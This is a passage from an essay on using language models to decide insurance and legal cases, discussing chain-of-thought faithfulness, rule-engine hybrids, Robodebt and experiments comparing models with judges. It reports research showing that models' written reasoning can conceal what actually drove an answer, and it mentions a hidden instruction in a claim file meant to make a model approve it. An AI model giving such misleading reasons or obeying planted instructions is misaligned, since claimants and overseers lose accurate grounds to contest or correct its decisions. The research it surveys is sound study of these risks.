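The second argument is that whoever decides a case has a duty to give reasons, and the reasons a model states may have little to do with what produced its answer. Suppose an earlier claims officer wrote "probably one to refuse" in the file for a patient's scan request. The model denies the scan, and its letter cites a missing physiotherapy record. If the note tipped the decision, the patient will send in the record and never learn about the note.

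In many experiments, researchers add a hint to a question, see whether the model changes its answer to match, and check whether its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing (2026)* cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which models trained to reason at length acknowledged relying on the hint less than 20% of the time.

Other experiments change the reasoning instead of the question. *Lie to Me (2026)* describes tests in which researchers cut short, paraphrased or inserted mistakes into the reasoning of Claude models. If the answer stays the same whatever happens to the reasoning, the reasoning probably did not produce it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability (2026)* cites evidence from such tests that larger models in particular may be unfaithful, meaning their written reasoning does not reflect how they reached the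 answer. It also cites a 2026 finding by Boppana and colleagues that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

Work by Emmons and colleagues, also cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, found that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer. *Lie to Me* mentions a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than non-reasoning models, although the researchers tested only one type of hint on one set of exam questions. The first finding is only partly reassuring for routine claims, because a model can often decide them without working through them in writing. The explanation in an ordinary denial letter may therefore be less faithful than the reasoning behind a hard case.

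*Faithfulness as Information Flow (2026)* gives a precise account of what goes wrong. Let P be the prompt, C the chain of thought and A the answer. In faithful reasoning, the prompt influences the answer through the written reasoning:

P → C → A

The reasoning, C, must be sufficient, complete and necessary. It is sufficient if knowing C reduces uncertainty about the answer, A, complete if C captures everything in P that bears on A, and necessary if changing C changes A. The imagined denial letter could be sufficient, because anyone who read about the missing record would expect a denial. But it is incomplete because it omits the officer's note, and it might also be unnecessary if the note alone would have led to the same answer.

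Judges and claims officers rationalise too. An officer may dislike a claimant from the first page and then look for grounds that would survive an appeal, without realising it. Like Konrad and colleagues, Chiao worries about double standards, since human decisions are often opaque too. An appeal court can check whether a judge's stated grounds support the judgment without knowing the judge's psychology, and it could check a model's grounds in the same way. But neither check would reveal an influence that the decision doesn't mention.

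Models have an advantage over judges here, because researchers can repeat a model's decision with one thing changed. An insurer can delete the officer's note and run the model again, but it cannot make a judge forget a piece of evidence. *Position (2026)* describes a test in which researchers change the factors that the model called decisive and check whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. For the scan, the insurer could add a record of six physiotherapy sessions and change nothing else. If the model still denied the claim, the missing record was not decisive.

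Developers can also use such tests in training, as *Position* proposes, so better models may largely resolve this objection. But the tests detect only the influences that somebody thinks to vary, and a hidden influence on a model would affect every file that contained it, whereas prejudices differ from one officer to another. A model that returns only probabilities can't give misleading explanations, but the insurer then has to find its reasons elsewhere.

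### Imitated judgment

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that a language model does not judge at all, which is a more radical claim than that it judges badly or conceals its grounds. They describe text generation as a walk through a network of words, in which a true continuation and a false one are the same kind of step. They then divide human judgment into seven stages and argue that the model does something different at each one.

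| Fault line | What people bring to a judgment | What a language model has, on this account |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Perception and social contact | Text |
| Parsing | A grasp of the situation | Text split into tokens |
| Experience | Memories, intuitions and learned concepts | Statistical associations between words |
| Motivation | Emotions and goals | No aims of its own |
| Causality | Causal models and reasoning about what would have happened otherwise | Correlations |
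| Metacognition | A sense of when they may be wrong, and the ability to withhold judgment | An answer every time |
| Value | Commitments, and something to lose | Probable next words |

Quattrociocchi and colleagues use the term "Epistemia" for a condition in which plausible language takes the place of weighing evidence, and people feel that they know something without having done the work of finding out. They argue that this harm does not depend on error rates, so it persists even when the answers are accurate.

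Their article is a conceptual argument with no new experiments, and some of its seven points are weaker than others. The claims about causal reasoning rest partly on tests that earlier models failed, and later models may pass them. The claim that a model must always answer is true only in the sense that it always produces some output. That output can be "unknown" or "none of these". (Whether models choose those options when they should is a matter for experiment.)

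Suppose a model's verdicts on scans are right more often than those of the insurer's best doctors. A patient who got the right answer would seem to have no complaint. Like the model, a rule engine has no experience, goals or values, yet nobody doubts its finding that 56 days is longer than six weeks for that reason. Lack of judgment therefore cannot disqualify a decider in general, and matters at most for conditions that require judgment, such as medical necessity.

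Much of the worry about verdicts from statistical models is about errors. A model that relies on the usual associations may fail on a case where they don't hold, and a good record on ordinary cases would not reveal this weakness. That is a reason to test models on unusual cases too. Passing those tests would answer this part of the objection.

The remaining concern is the model's effect on the people around it. After the insurer's model had been right for five years, the staff might have stopped assessing scans themselves. If the model then started to make mistakes, perhaps because treatment had changed, nobody there might be able to tell. Better verdicts make this problem worse, since they give staff less reason to keep up their skills. But the problem comes from how the insurer organises its work, and the remedies that Quattrociocchi and colleagues suggest are mostly organisational. They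 want human review with clear accountability where the stakes are high, and they want organisations to disclose what a system did not do, such as checking its sources. The risk of losing skills is a good reason to keep people able to judge, but it does not show that a correct verdict from a model wrongs the person who receives it.

### The meaning of "medically necessary"

The insurer's policy covers scans that are "medically necessary" but doesn't define the phrase. It could mean that the scan is needed to find the cause of the pain, that it is likely to change the treatment, or that no cheaper test would do as well. Even people who accept the second meaning can disagree about how likely a change must be. If the doctor thinks there is a 20% chance that the scan will change the treatment, one careful officer could approve it and another refuse.

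Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, 2026) examine how language models treat terms such as "medically necessary". They distinguish ambiguity, where a term has several separate meanings, from vagueness, where one meaning has unclear boundaries. "Medically necessary" is both ambiguous and vague. Ambiguity collapse occurs when a term allows several legitimate readings and a model settles on one, bypassing the ways people normally debate the term's meaning and justify a choice.

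The *Snell* insurance case depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT about the word's ordinary meaning and got an unqualified yes, although other prompts produced the opposite answer. A judge would ordinarily compare definitions, weigh the consequences and publish reasons that later courts could criticise or distinguish. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that the model's answer instead presented an evaluative choice as a fact, which they call normative smuggling. A letter stating that a scan "is not medically necessary" can do the same, because it looks like a finding about the patient's back but also depends on a view about what the insurer ought to pay for.

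Officers and courts settle the meaning of terms every day, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that a model differs from them in three ways. It can apply one reading to an enormous number of cases. People are more inclined to treat its polished answer as final. And institutions, unlike a model, usually settle meanings through procedures with identifiable authors, whose choices others can appeal.

This also complicates the argument from noise, in which disagreement between officers is a sign of error. When a term is open to interpretation, two officers who disagree may both have read it reasonably. Their disagreement is still unfair to the patient who got the stricter officer, but it also shows the insurer that its policy is unclear, and appeals may force the insurer to decide what the term means. A model that always required a 30% chance that treatment would change would remove the disagreement,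 and with it the evidence that the policy is unclear. The insurer would in effect have replaced a standard with a rule, without publishing the rule or perhaps even knowing what it was.

One reply is that somebody has to decide what "medically necessary" means, at least for this patient, because the scan must be either approved or refused. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models must often choose one reading to be useful. Their objection is therefore strongest against undisclosed choices, and an insurer can disclose them. They describe a method for content moderation, proposed by Dave Wilner, in which a model applies several paraphrases of the same policy to a case. If the verdicts differ, the case goes back to the people who write the policy. The insurer could do this with the three meanings of "medically necessary", letting the model approve a scan that qualifies under all of them and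 sending cases to a person when the verdicts differ. Its letters could also state which meaning it had used.

A better model would be better at detecting phrases with more than one possible reading and listing those readings. It could not discover which one the insurer should adopt if the policy and the law leave that undecided. Agreement between models would not help either. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think it might be worse than disagreement, because it would make it seem that only one reading had ever been possible.

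### Judges who could be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that judgment in a democracy is legitimate partly because the people who judge could themselves be judged. Judges should decide with the thought that they could have been in the other person's place. A claims officer may one day need a scan, and a juror may one day be a defendant. The paper's main example is the criminal jury. Because a machine cannot be tried and punished, they conclude that it should not try people, and that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

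In a second article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) describe this argument as a reason for humans to keep making some decisions even if machines become demonstrably better by every measure of outcomes. They add that role reversal makes mercy possible, and that mercy is central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle.

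A program could produce lenient results. Suppose a patient in severe pain asks for a scan after 41 days, when the policy requires more than 42. The insurer could write an exception for severe pain and have a program apply it. But the patient would then be entitled to the scan, whereas mercy is usually thought to be something nobody can claim as a right. That distinction supports Henderson and Brennan-Marquez. It also limits their argument, because many officials in regulated domains have no power to be merciful. A tax official who cancels a debt out of sympathy may be breaking the law. The argument therefore matters most where the law gives the decider discretion, as it often does in sentencing.

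Existing deciders also differ in how likely they are to face the kind of verdict they give. A well-paid judge is unlikely ever to depend on the benefit at issue in a welfare appeal, and an insurance company, which formally decides an injury claim, cannot be injured. If these deciders are acceptable, then a decider does not always have to be exposed to the kind of verdict it gives.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, offers the most direct reply, which is that role reversal is valuable because it serves other ends, and AI judges might serve those ends in another way. For example, if its purpose is to stop deciders from imposing burdens they would never accept themselves, the people subject to a model's verdicts could have a say in the rules it applies and the power to withdraw it. This will not satisfy someone who values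 role reversal for its own sake, and neither would any gain in accuracy. An answer to the objection would have to come from the institutions that appoint and control the model.

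## The case for letting the model read and the rules decide

Several of these objections concern the step from the facts of a case to its verdict. Supporters of a third position would give that step to a rule engine and use the language model only to read the file. The rules would then be applied in code that people can inspect.

### The spinal scan, step by step

Somebody must define "other treatment" before an engine can check whether the patient has tried it, as the invented insurer requires. Evolent (2026), a company that reviews requests for care for health plans, gives a definition in its guideline for MRI scans of the lower back. Treatment must last at least six weeks within the last six months, and it should combine an active component, such as physical therapy, with an inactive one, such as medication. Home exercises count only if a physician, physical therapist or chiropractor provided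 a plan and a later record shows that the patient completed it or had a medical reason not to.

Suppose the insurer adopts this definition and the reading design of Handschuh and colleagues. The model reads the scan file and reports that the pain began on 3 March, that a doctor referred the patient to physiotherapy, and that home exercises brought little relief. The host, the program that passes documents to the model, confirms that the quotation supporting each statement is genuine.

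An acceptance rule then checks whether that kind of document can establish that kind of fact. The insurer could accept a referral as proof that a doctor ordered physiotherapy, but not that the patient went. The rule would not catch every misreading. If the doctor's letter also mentioned an attack of back pain in January, the model could wrongly report the January date and support it with a genuine quotation.

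| Condition | Admitted facts | State |
|---|---|---|
| Pain for more than six weeks | Pain began 3 March, request made 28 April | Satisfied (56 days) |
| Other treatment tried | Referral to physiotherapy, home exercises with little relief | Unknown (no exercise plan, record of completion or medication) |
| Medically necessary | None | Unknown until a clinician answers |

No condition has failed, so the engine does not deny the claim. Two are unknown, so it requests more information, and it can specify the missing records because the rules list what would satisfy a condition. Suppose the patient then sends a physiotherapist's record of sessions from 10 March to 24 April and a prescription for painkillers from the same weeks. The model reads the new documents, and the engine calculates that 45 days is more than 42 and marks the treatment condition as satisfied. A clinician must still judge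 medical necessity, and the engine uses that answer as another fact. If the insurer later learns that the physiotherapy record belonged to another patient, it can withdraw the document, and the engine removes every conclusion that depended on it.

### Five invariants

Handschuh and colleagues set five invariants, which are conditions that must hold however a designer combines a model with rules.

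1. Model text is data. The engine never runs rules or code written by a model until a check has admitted them. If a letter in the file contained a hidden instruction to approve the claim, the model might report a false fact, but it could not issue an approval.
2. Every model answer is a dated observation. The host stores it with the prompt, the model and the inputs, so that somebody hearing an appeal can replay the case.
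3. Rules decide. They determine whether a statement counts, what happens next and when the case is complete.
4. Evidence decides acceptance. The host records the model's confidence as a number, but a statement becomes a fact because of something the rules can check, such as a quotation.
5. Failures stay distinct. A failed call to the model, a reply in the wrong format, an unclear judgment and a fact that nobody knows are four different results. Otherwise a server fault could look like a missing record, and the patient would get a letter asking for a document already in the file.

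These conditions answer much of the objection that the stated reasons for a decision can leave out its actual cause. No rule refers to an officer's note such as "probably one to refuse". The note could still distort how the model reads other material, but a person can check each reading against the stored quotations. The patient can also see which fact or rule to contest. Because the same admitted facts always produce the same verdict, any inconsistency between similar cases must come from the model's reading or from the people who supply judgments.

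All this depends on the surrounding code. Handschuh and colleagues examined a hackathon system in which a host function rewrote the model's replies before passing them to the rules. The function changed some "unclear" replies to yes or no and recorded a yes when it could not reach the model, so the rules ran correctly on answers the model had never given.

### The hybrid against the model alone

Handschuh and colleagues compared such a hybrid with a model working alone to find out when the hybrid is worth building. They fixed the designs and criteria of their studies in advance. The largest study used invented intake interviews of 4 to 96 questions. In the hybrid, rules chose each question and derived the result, while models phrased the questions and judged the answers. The model working alone had the same rules in its instructions and applied them during the conversation.

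The hybrid was right in all 770 of its runs. The model alone was about as good up to 48 questions, with at least 58 of 60 runs right at each length, but it got only 39 of 60 right at 64 questions and 31 of 60 at 96. Handschuh and colleagues classed 45 of those 50 errors as unsafe. The hybrid also worked with weaker models. With its step-by-step reasoning turned off, the same model decided 10 of 30 conversations correctly alone and all 30 in the hybrid.

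The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the interviews were synthetic, so every condition was checkable and every case had a right answer under the rules. A rule engine cannot misapply rules, so the 770 runs mainly tested whether a model could judge short answers to single questions, which are easier to read than a doctor's letter. Most of the measurements also came from one family of models, and a stronger model would probably stay accurate beyond 48 questions. The drop in accuracy at 64 questions still matters to an insurer, who could not tell from a fluent conversation that the model had started to skip rules.

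Other tests favoured the model alone. On a clean review of five documents, it was right in all 12 runs, cost 0.28 cents a case against 0.72 for the hybrid, and took a third of the time. When the reader was a small open model with 8 billion parameters, the hybrid's demand for exact quotations cut the share of values extracted correctly from 60% to 45%. The small model often found the right value but could not quote the text exactly, so the rule rejected the value.

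In a test of telephone triage with 14 simulated callers, the model alone was right in 274 of 280 runs and the hybrid in only 243. The hybrid's errors could be traced, through its recorded verdicts and reasons, to a single fault in the model that judged answers. After a correction in one place, the hybrid was right in 278 of 280 runs, and in 199 of 200 with new callers. The correction only brought the hybrid level with the model alone, but it shows a practical advantage, since nobody can repair a mistake in a model's own verdicts by changing one line.

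The hybrid's advantage on documents was clearest for questions about many cases at once. Working from 100 agreements (376 documents), the model alone answered single questions correctly but got none of six exhaustive lists exactly right. The hybrid, which used rules to compile the lists from extracted facts, answered all ten questions correctly. An insurer that found a fault in its physiotherapy rule would need such a list to identify every patient it had wrongly refused. Reading all the documents cost 43.6 cents, about as much as putting 36 questions directly to the model, so the hybrid pays off only for a file that people consult often.

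Some evidence comes from health insurance. *From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment* (Pokharel, Hassanzadeh and Agrawal, 2026) describes a system that finds the part of a health plan governing a medical procedure. A model describes each procedure with yes-or-no attributes, such as whether it is surgical, and turns the plan's text into rules. A rule engine then finds the rule that matches. This approach cut the cost of model calls by 44% and raised the F1 score, which penalises both missed and false matches, by 4.5%. But the system deals with types of procedure, not a particular patient's condition, and human reviewers still decide the claims. Because a model also writes the rules, one bad rule would mislead reviewers about every claim it matched.

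De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González (2026), researchers at the bank Santander, obtained a larger gain with invented banking cases in *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*. They gave a model a written policy, then moved the clear-cut decisions into fixed rules outside it. For example, the rules declined a case with a sanctions flag and a risk score above 0.9 without consulting the model. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, accuracy rose from 0.43 to 0.88. But a rule-based score had also defined the right answers, which gave the fixed rules an advantage they would not have in a real bank. When the researchers removed information from the files, accuracy with the fixed rules fell to 0.285, only slightly above the model's 0.204. Rules cannot make up for missing facts, so a designer has to decide what the engine should do when facts are missing.

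### True, false or unknown

Handschuh and colleagues accept a statement because of its quotation, while Besanson (2026), in *Probabilistic Sensing, Deterministic Authority*, relies on the model's scores, but only after measuring how reliable they are. For each possible value of a fact, the model gives a score between 0 and 1, and two thresholds turn the score into true, false or unknown. With thresholds of 0.9 and 0.1, a score of 0.95 for "attended physiotherapy" would count as true, 0.05 as false and 0.6 as unknown. Where a fact has several possible values, such as dates, the engine accepts a value only if it alone counts as true.

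Besanson sets the thresholds on test documents, choosing for "true" the lowest threshold that at most 1% of documents without the statement would reach. The model reports only what a document states, for example that a manager approved a change on 1 June. Code then works out whether the approval is recent enough to be valid. If a fact needed for the verdict is unknown, the engine denies the request.

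This makes it possible to limit the damage from misreading. Let eᵢ be the probability that the engine admits a wrong value for fact i, and uᵢ the probability that the fact is unknown. Compare the engine's verdict with the verdict it would give if it had the true facts. If every reading is right, the facts are the same in both cases and so are the verdicts. A changed verdict therefore requires at least one wrong or unknown fact. The probability that at least one of several things happens is never greater than the sum of their separate probabilities, so

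P(changed verdict) ≤ Σ(eᵢ + uᵢ)

For wrongful approvals the limit is lower. Since an unknown fact leads to denial, the engine approves only when it has a value for every fact. A wrongful approval therefore requires at least one wrong value:

P(wrongful approval) ≤ Σeᵢ

Suppose the insurer's engine relies on a model for the date the pain began and whether the patient attended physiotherapy. Each fact is wrongly admitted 1% of the time. The date is unknown 3% of the time, and physiotherapy attendance 5%. Wrongful approvals can then make up at most 1% + 1% = 2% of requests, and changed verdicts at most 1% + 1% + 3% + 5% = 10%. These limits hold even if the errors tend to occur together, as when a blurred page makes both facts hard to read.

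The insurer would have to show that its error rates are that low. Besanson tested 150 documents to estimate each rate, and even with no errors among them, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is 1.98%. To support a claim of 1%, the insurer would need to test about 300 documents in a row without an error, and those documents would have to resemble the ones it receives.

Besanson tested the method on invented records of proposed changes to computer systems, using Jev and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic. The study took 36,000 model calls and cost $8.26. In some records, a statement was missing or a later comment contradicted it. Of 21,000 verdicts, 13 flipped from deny to allow, all from three contradictory records that the study used repeatedly. In one of them, the right verdict was deny because an approval had expired. An added comment claimed that the approval log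 was empty, and Jev read the record as having no approval. The rules for that case denied a change if its approval had expired, but not if it had no approval at all, so the engine allowed the change.

No rate of wrongful approval exceeded its limit, but the limits were too loose for this to be a hard test. In the main experiment, every limit was at least 3.95%, while the highest observed rate was 0.14%. One limit on changed verdicts was above 100%, so no system could have exceeded it. The documents were also short and followed templates. Besanson's mathematics holds for any documents, but error rates may be higher on longer or less uniform ones.

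The bound covers only errors in reading. It compares the engine's verdicts with those the same engine would reach given better facts, and it assumes that the other recorded facts are true. If every reading were perfect, the bound would be zero even if the insurer's rule were wrong and every verdict unjust.

### Conditions that resist coding

Handschuh and colleagues advise against using a model as a reader when the decision itself is the unknown. This happens quickly, even with a detailed guideline. Evolent's runs to 25 pages and specifies many conditions closely, but one of its definitions of failed treatment is a "lack of meaningful improvement after a full course of treatment". The model can quote a statement that exercises brought "little relief", but whether that amounts to no meaningful improvement is a judgment that can't be calculated from the admitted facts. For cases the guideline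 does not address, Evolent falls back on widely accepted standards of care.

Supporters can reply that the rules need not decide everything. In a pattern that Handschuh and colleagues call Division by Competence, rules settle the cases they cover and send the rest to a person, with a model's assessment attached as a note. This is a sensible answer, but nobody has yet measured how many cases would be left for people to decide. If rules could settle 90% of scan requests, the insurer's clinicians would have time to consider the others properly, but if they could settle only 20%, the insurer would have automated little more than the paperwork. Someone must also decide which conditions the rules should handle, and Rhodes found that models often disagree about this.

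Turning a model's reading into a fact can also discard information that a rule needs. In an example from *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026), an AI system assigns a patient a 70% probability of two less serious diagnoses, acid reflux and musculoskeletal pain, and a 30% probability of three serious ones. A coverage rule that receives the full list calculates a risk of 5.57% and approves the test. A rule that requires a serious cause to be more likely than not denies it. The request normally includes only diagnosis codes, so the doctor's choice of codes can determine the answer before any rule runs.

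Besanson found that neither model's scores were calibrated, although they did help to separate true statements from false ones. Passing the scores to the rules as probabilities is the obvious remedy, but a rule that multiplied them would give a figure more precise than the evidence supports. For facts like a date, three states are probably enough. Where the policy depends on a risk, the insurer needs probabilities that it has tested against outcomes.

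### The cost of an unknown fact

Denying whenever a fact is unknown keeps wrongful approvals rare, but the applicant bears the risk of error. In Besanson's main experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 45 of 700 verdicts even when the documents were clear, and every change was a wrongful denial. These denials happened because the model's scores for one answer, that no approval was on record, were so poorly separated that no threshold met the 1% target, and the engine could never accept that answer.

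Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm a wrongful denial does. Handschuh and colleagues discuss a similar rule for bank transfers, where holding a genuine payment delays it by a day, while releasing a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. They recommend the rule only if the cautious outcome does much less harm than the lenient one and passes the case to a person or a later step. A delayed software change probably meets both conditions, but a refused scan may not, and a stopped benefit can leave somebody without money for food.

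The burden also falls unevenly. Under Evolent's guideline, a patient who cannot take part in treatment may still qualify with a documented medical reason, but a therapy office closing does not count. A patient whose clinic shut after two weeks would have to find another or go without the scan, unless another part of the guideline applied. People with a regular doctor and well-kept records will more often have what the rules require.

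Besanson also tested sending unknown cases to a person instead of denying them. With three in ten statements missing or contradicted, the engine using Jev decided only 60% of cases, but the share of its verdicts that changed fell from 10.7% to 1.7%. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it decided 41% of cases. This is clearly the better policy for scans and benefits, although it loses much of the saving that made automation attractive.

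### Robodebt

A rule engine applies an unlawful rule as consistently as a lawful one. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which the Department of Human Services ran from July 2015 to November 2019, shows how much harm this can do. People on welfare benefits had to report their income every fortnight. As Information Age explains, the department took each person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 and compared the result with the fortnightly reports. If they differed, it automatically raised a debt.

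Someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Their annual income is 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The calculation would treat that A$1,000 as undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits and produce a debt, although the person owed nothing.

The scheme wrongly treated an average as evidence of what a person earned in a particular fortnight, much as a model might assume that patients with referrals attend physiotherapy. No language model was involved, and the division was correct. Raising debts this way also breached the Social Security Act. Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission into the scheme, called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" in a preface reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

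The department sent debt notices to 526,000 people, according to Information Age. Mortgage Business puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, and The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government agreed to settle for A$1.2 billion in 2020.

Robodebt also placed the burden of supplying missing evidence on the people least able to supply it. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes recipients who could not answer the letters because of disadvantage, disability or distress. A rules engine that denies a claim whenever a fact is unknown would treat such people the same way, however accurately its model read the replies it received.

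A language model might have helped by extracting fortnightly earnings from payslips at little cost, and an acceptance rule could have prevented an average from being treated as a fact. But the department would have written that rule too. The fault was also easy to find, since the whole method was one division. Tribunal members rejected averaging in numerous appeals, and APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, records heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The department kept using the method for almost three more years.

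## Do language models apply rules as well as people do?

A rule engine is worth building mainly if language models are bad at applying rules, while the argument for letting models decide cases requires them to apply rules about as well as the officials who do it now. To decide the spinal scan case, a model has to find the facts in a disordered file, apply the policy to them, and write a letter that justifies the result. It could be excellent at one of these tasks and poor at another. Most experiments so far test how well a model applies a given rule to facts somebody else has already established.

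### A war-crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave language models an appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment by Spamann and Klöhn. The case came from the Yugoslavia war-crimes tribunal. A senior officer had supplied forces that attacked civilians, and a trial court had convicted him of aiding their crimes. The question on appeal was whether the prosecution had to prove that he had specifically directed his help towards those crimes. About half the judges received an earlier decision that required no such proof and so supported the conviction, while the others received one that required it and so supported reversal.

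The experimenters also varied the defendant's later attitude. In one version he regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation after the war, and in the other he ridiculed the tribunal. This has little or no bearing on the legal question, so a judge who followed only the law would respond to the precedent and ignore the defendant's character.

The judges did roughly the opposite. When the precedent supported conviction, all the judges given the unsympathetic defendant upheld the conviction, but only 40% of those given the sympathetic one did. Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, 25 times on each of the four versions. They also compared it with 91 law students who had decided the same appeal. The table gives the share of each group that upheld the conviction.

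| Decider | Precedent supports conviction | Precedent supports reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Federal judges | 65% | 86% |
| Law students | 92% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 76% |

GPT-4o's decisions, like the students', shifted towards the precedent and didn't change significantly with the defendant's character. But it still upheld about three-quarters of the convictions when the precedent supported overturning them. Posner and Saran suspect that it is biased towards affirming, perhaps because most real appeals fail. Upholding those convictions wasn't strictly an error, since the precedent was persuasive rather than binding. The comparison is also uneven, because the judges had only an hour and GPT-4o worked from its own summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent. The full documents were too long for it to read.

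The pattern mostly held for other models. In 12 of 14 further runs, which used seven models at various temperatures, the models' decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'. The exception was GPT-4.1, which at one temperature responded to the precedent in the wrong direction.

### Kansas or Nebraska

Few judges ever hear a war-crimes appeal, so *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) uses a car accident case instead, one that Klerman and Spamann had earlier given to 61 US federal judges. A passenger suffers severe injuries while her friend is driving, and a court values her pain and other non-economic losses at $750,000. Nebraska law would give her the full amount, but Kansas law at the time capped such damages at $250,000. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

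The experiment has a 2×2×2 design, meaning that it varies three things with two values each and so produces eight versions of the case.

- The court sits in Wyoming or in South Dakota.
- The accident happens in Kansas while both friends live in Nebraska, or the other way round.
- Either the passenger or the driver is the more sympathetic (a paramedic, for example, instead of a drug dealer).

Wyoming has a rule that judges apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota has a standard that judges apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which the experimenters took to mean the state where both friends lived. Since the accident never happens in the friends' home state, courts in the two states should reach opposite results on the same accident.

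| Court | Accident | Shared home | Expected law | Judges who chose it | GPT-5 runs that chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming (rule) | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |

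GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 200 runs, while the judges gave it 52% of the time. Sympathy had no significant effect on GPT-5's answers or the judges'.

The 52% combines two very different results. Judges followed the Wyoming rule in 10 of 13 cases (77%) and the South Dakota standard in 22 of 48 (46%). Most of the judges happened to receive the standard, so most of the gap between judges and model comes from those cases. Thirteen judges are too few to show how well judges apply a rule.

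Posner and Saran also acknowledge a confound, because the two courts' laws differ in content as well as form. One court has a rule that favours the law of the place of the accident, while South Dakota has a standard that favours the law of the shared home. Judges may have done worse in South Dakota because a standard constrains them less, or because they prefer the law of the place where an accident happened. Averaged over the eight versions, they applied that law 66% of the time, although it was the expected answer in only half of them. Separating the two explanations would also require a court with a rule that favours the shared home and one with a standard that favours the place of the accident.

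Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's perfect score. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the law in 92% of runs, GPT-4o in 90%, o4-mini in 79%, Llama 4 Maverick in 75%, and Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 in 50%. GPT-4.1 always followed the standard and never followed the rule, apparently because it chose the law of the shared home regardless of what the court's own law required. It would therefore have scored 100% on a test set only in South Dakota.

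### Error, discretion or justice

Whether GPT-5 did better than the judges depends on why 29 of them departed from the expected answer. Many made a plain mistake about the driver's move to another state after the accident. The legal test depends on where the parties lived when the accident happened, and 14 of the 26 judges who departed from the expected answer in South Dakota got this wrong in their written reasons.

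Other judges may have used discretion that the law gave them. South Dakota follows the Restatement, an influential summary of American law, under which judges weigh the place of the injury, the place of the conduct that caused it, the parties' homes, and the centre of their relationship. On damages, a shared home state is only "likely" to have the strongest connection. One judge preferred Kansas law because the car rental, the accident, and the passenger's treatment all took place there. Posner and Saran doubt that this reasoning is necessarily wrong. If they are right, the standard had no single correct answer, and GPT-5's perfect score under it shows only that the model agreed with the experimenters.

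Some judges may also have thought the cap unjust. The file described the passenger's injuries in gruesome detail, and the cap would have cut her award by two-thirds. Judges applied it in 31% of cases, although the experimenters' reading of the law required it in 46%. Two judges in Wyoming avoided it by invoking a public-policy exception. The sample is too small to show that judges dislike caps, but such a dislike would not be unusual, since fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps on non-economic damages.

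Legal theorists have long disagreed about such departures. Formalists hold that judges should apply rules and precedents whether or not they like the result. Realists argue that judges also respond to morality and policy, and many think this makes the law work better. A formalist would therefore say that GPT-5 outperformed the judges, while a realist would say that some of the judges may have prevented an injustice that GPT-5 would have allowed.

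Formalists and realists would also read the New York bail study differently. Posner and Saran point out that many judges there considered public safety and the seriousness of the crime, although the statute did not allow this. A formalist would say the algorithm did better partly because it kept to the statute. A realist would reply that the judges were adapting a narrow statute to real dangers, which helps maintain public confidence in the courts.

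Posner and Saran lean towards the realists. The models decided the war-crimes appeal much as students did, and few people think students would make better judges than professionals, so Posner and Saran infer that the models judged worse than the judges did. One exercise is too little evidence for this, because students could be better than judges at following a precedent in a set problem and still lack other abilities that a judge needs. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), Posner and Saran had already argued that AI should support human judges instead of trying to replicate everything they do.

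GPT-4o's formalism was also hard to change with instructions. When Posner and Saran told it to decide the sympathetic defendant's appeal as a legal realist, it still upheld the conviction every time and merely added policy arguments in favour of the precedent.

The formalist measure is better for most verdicts in regulated domains. A claims officer usually has no power to bend the policy for a patient who seems deserving, and doing so would be unfair to others who seem less deserving. But faithfully applying a bad rule still produces bad decisions, as happened with Robodebt.

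### Chains of exceptions

Wyoming's rule fits in one sentence, but statutes and insurance policies often have exceptions, and exceptions to the exceptions. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested models on such chains in *Confidently Wrong*. Their study comes from Aethis, which is developing a rule engine for eligibility decisions and so has an interest in finding that models fail.

One of their tests uses an invented statute on who may join a spacecraft's crew. Applicants need 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. Those aged 60 or over are exempt from this requirement, unless the mission is orbital. Anyone with at least 1,000 hours is exempt whatever their age and whatever the mission. Let R mean that the applicant has the hours and the licence, S that the applicant is 60 or over, O that the mission is orbital, and V that the applicant has at least 1,000 hours. Then

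passes = R or (S and not O) or V

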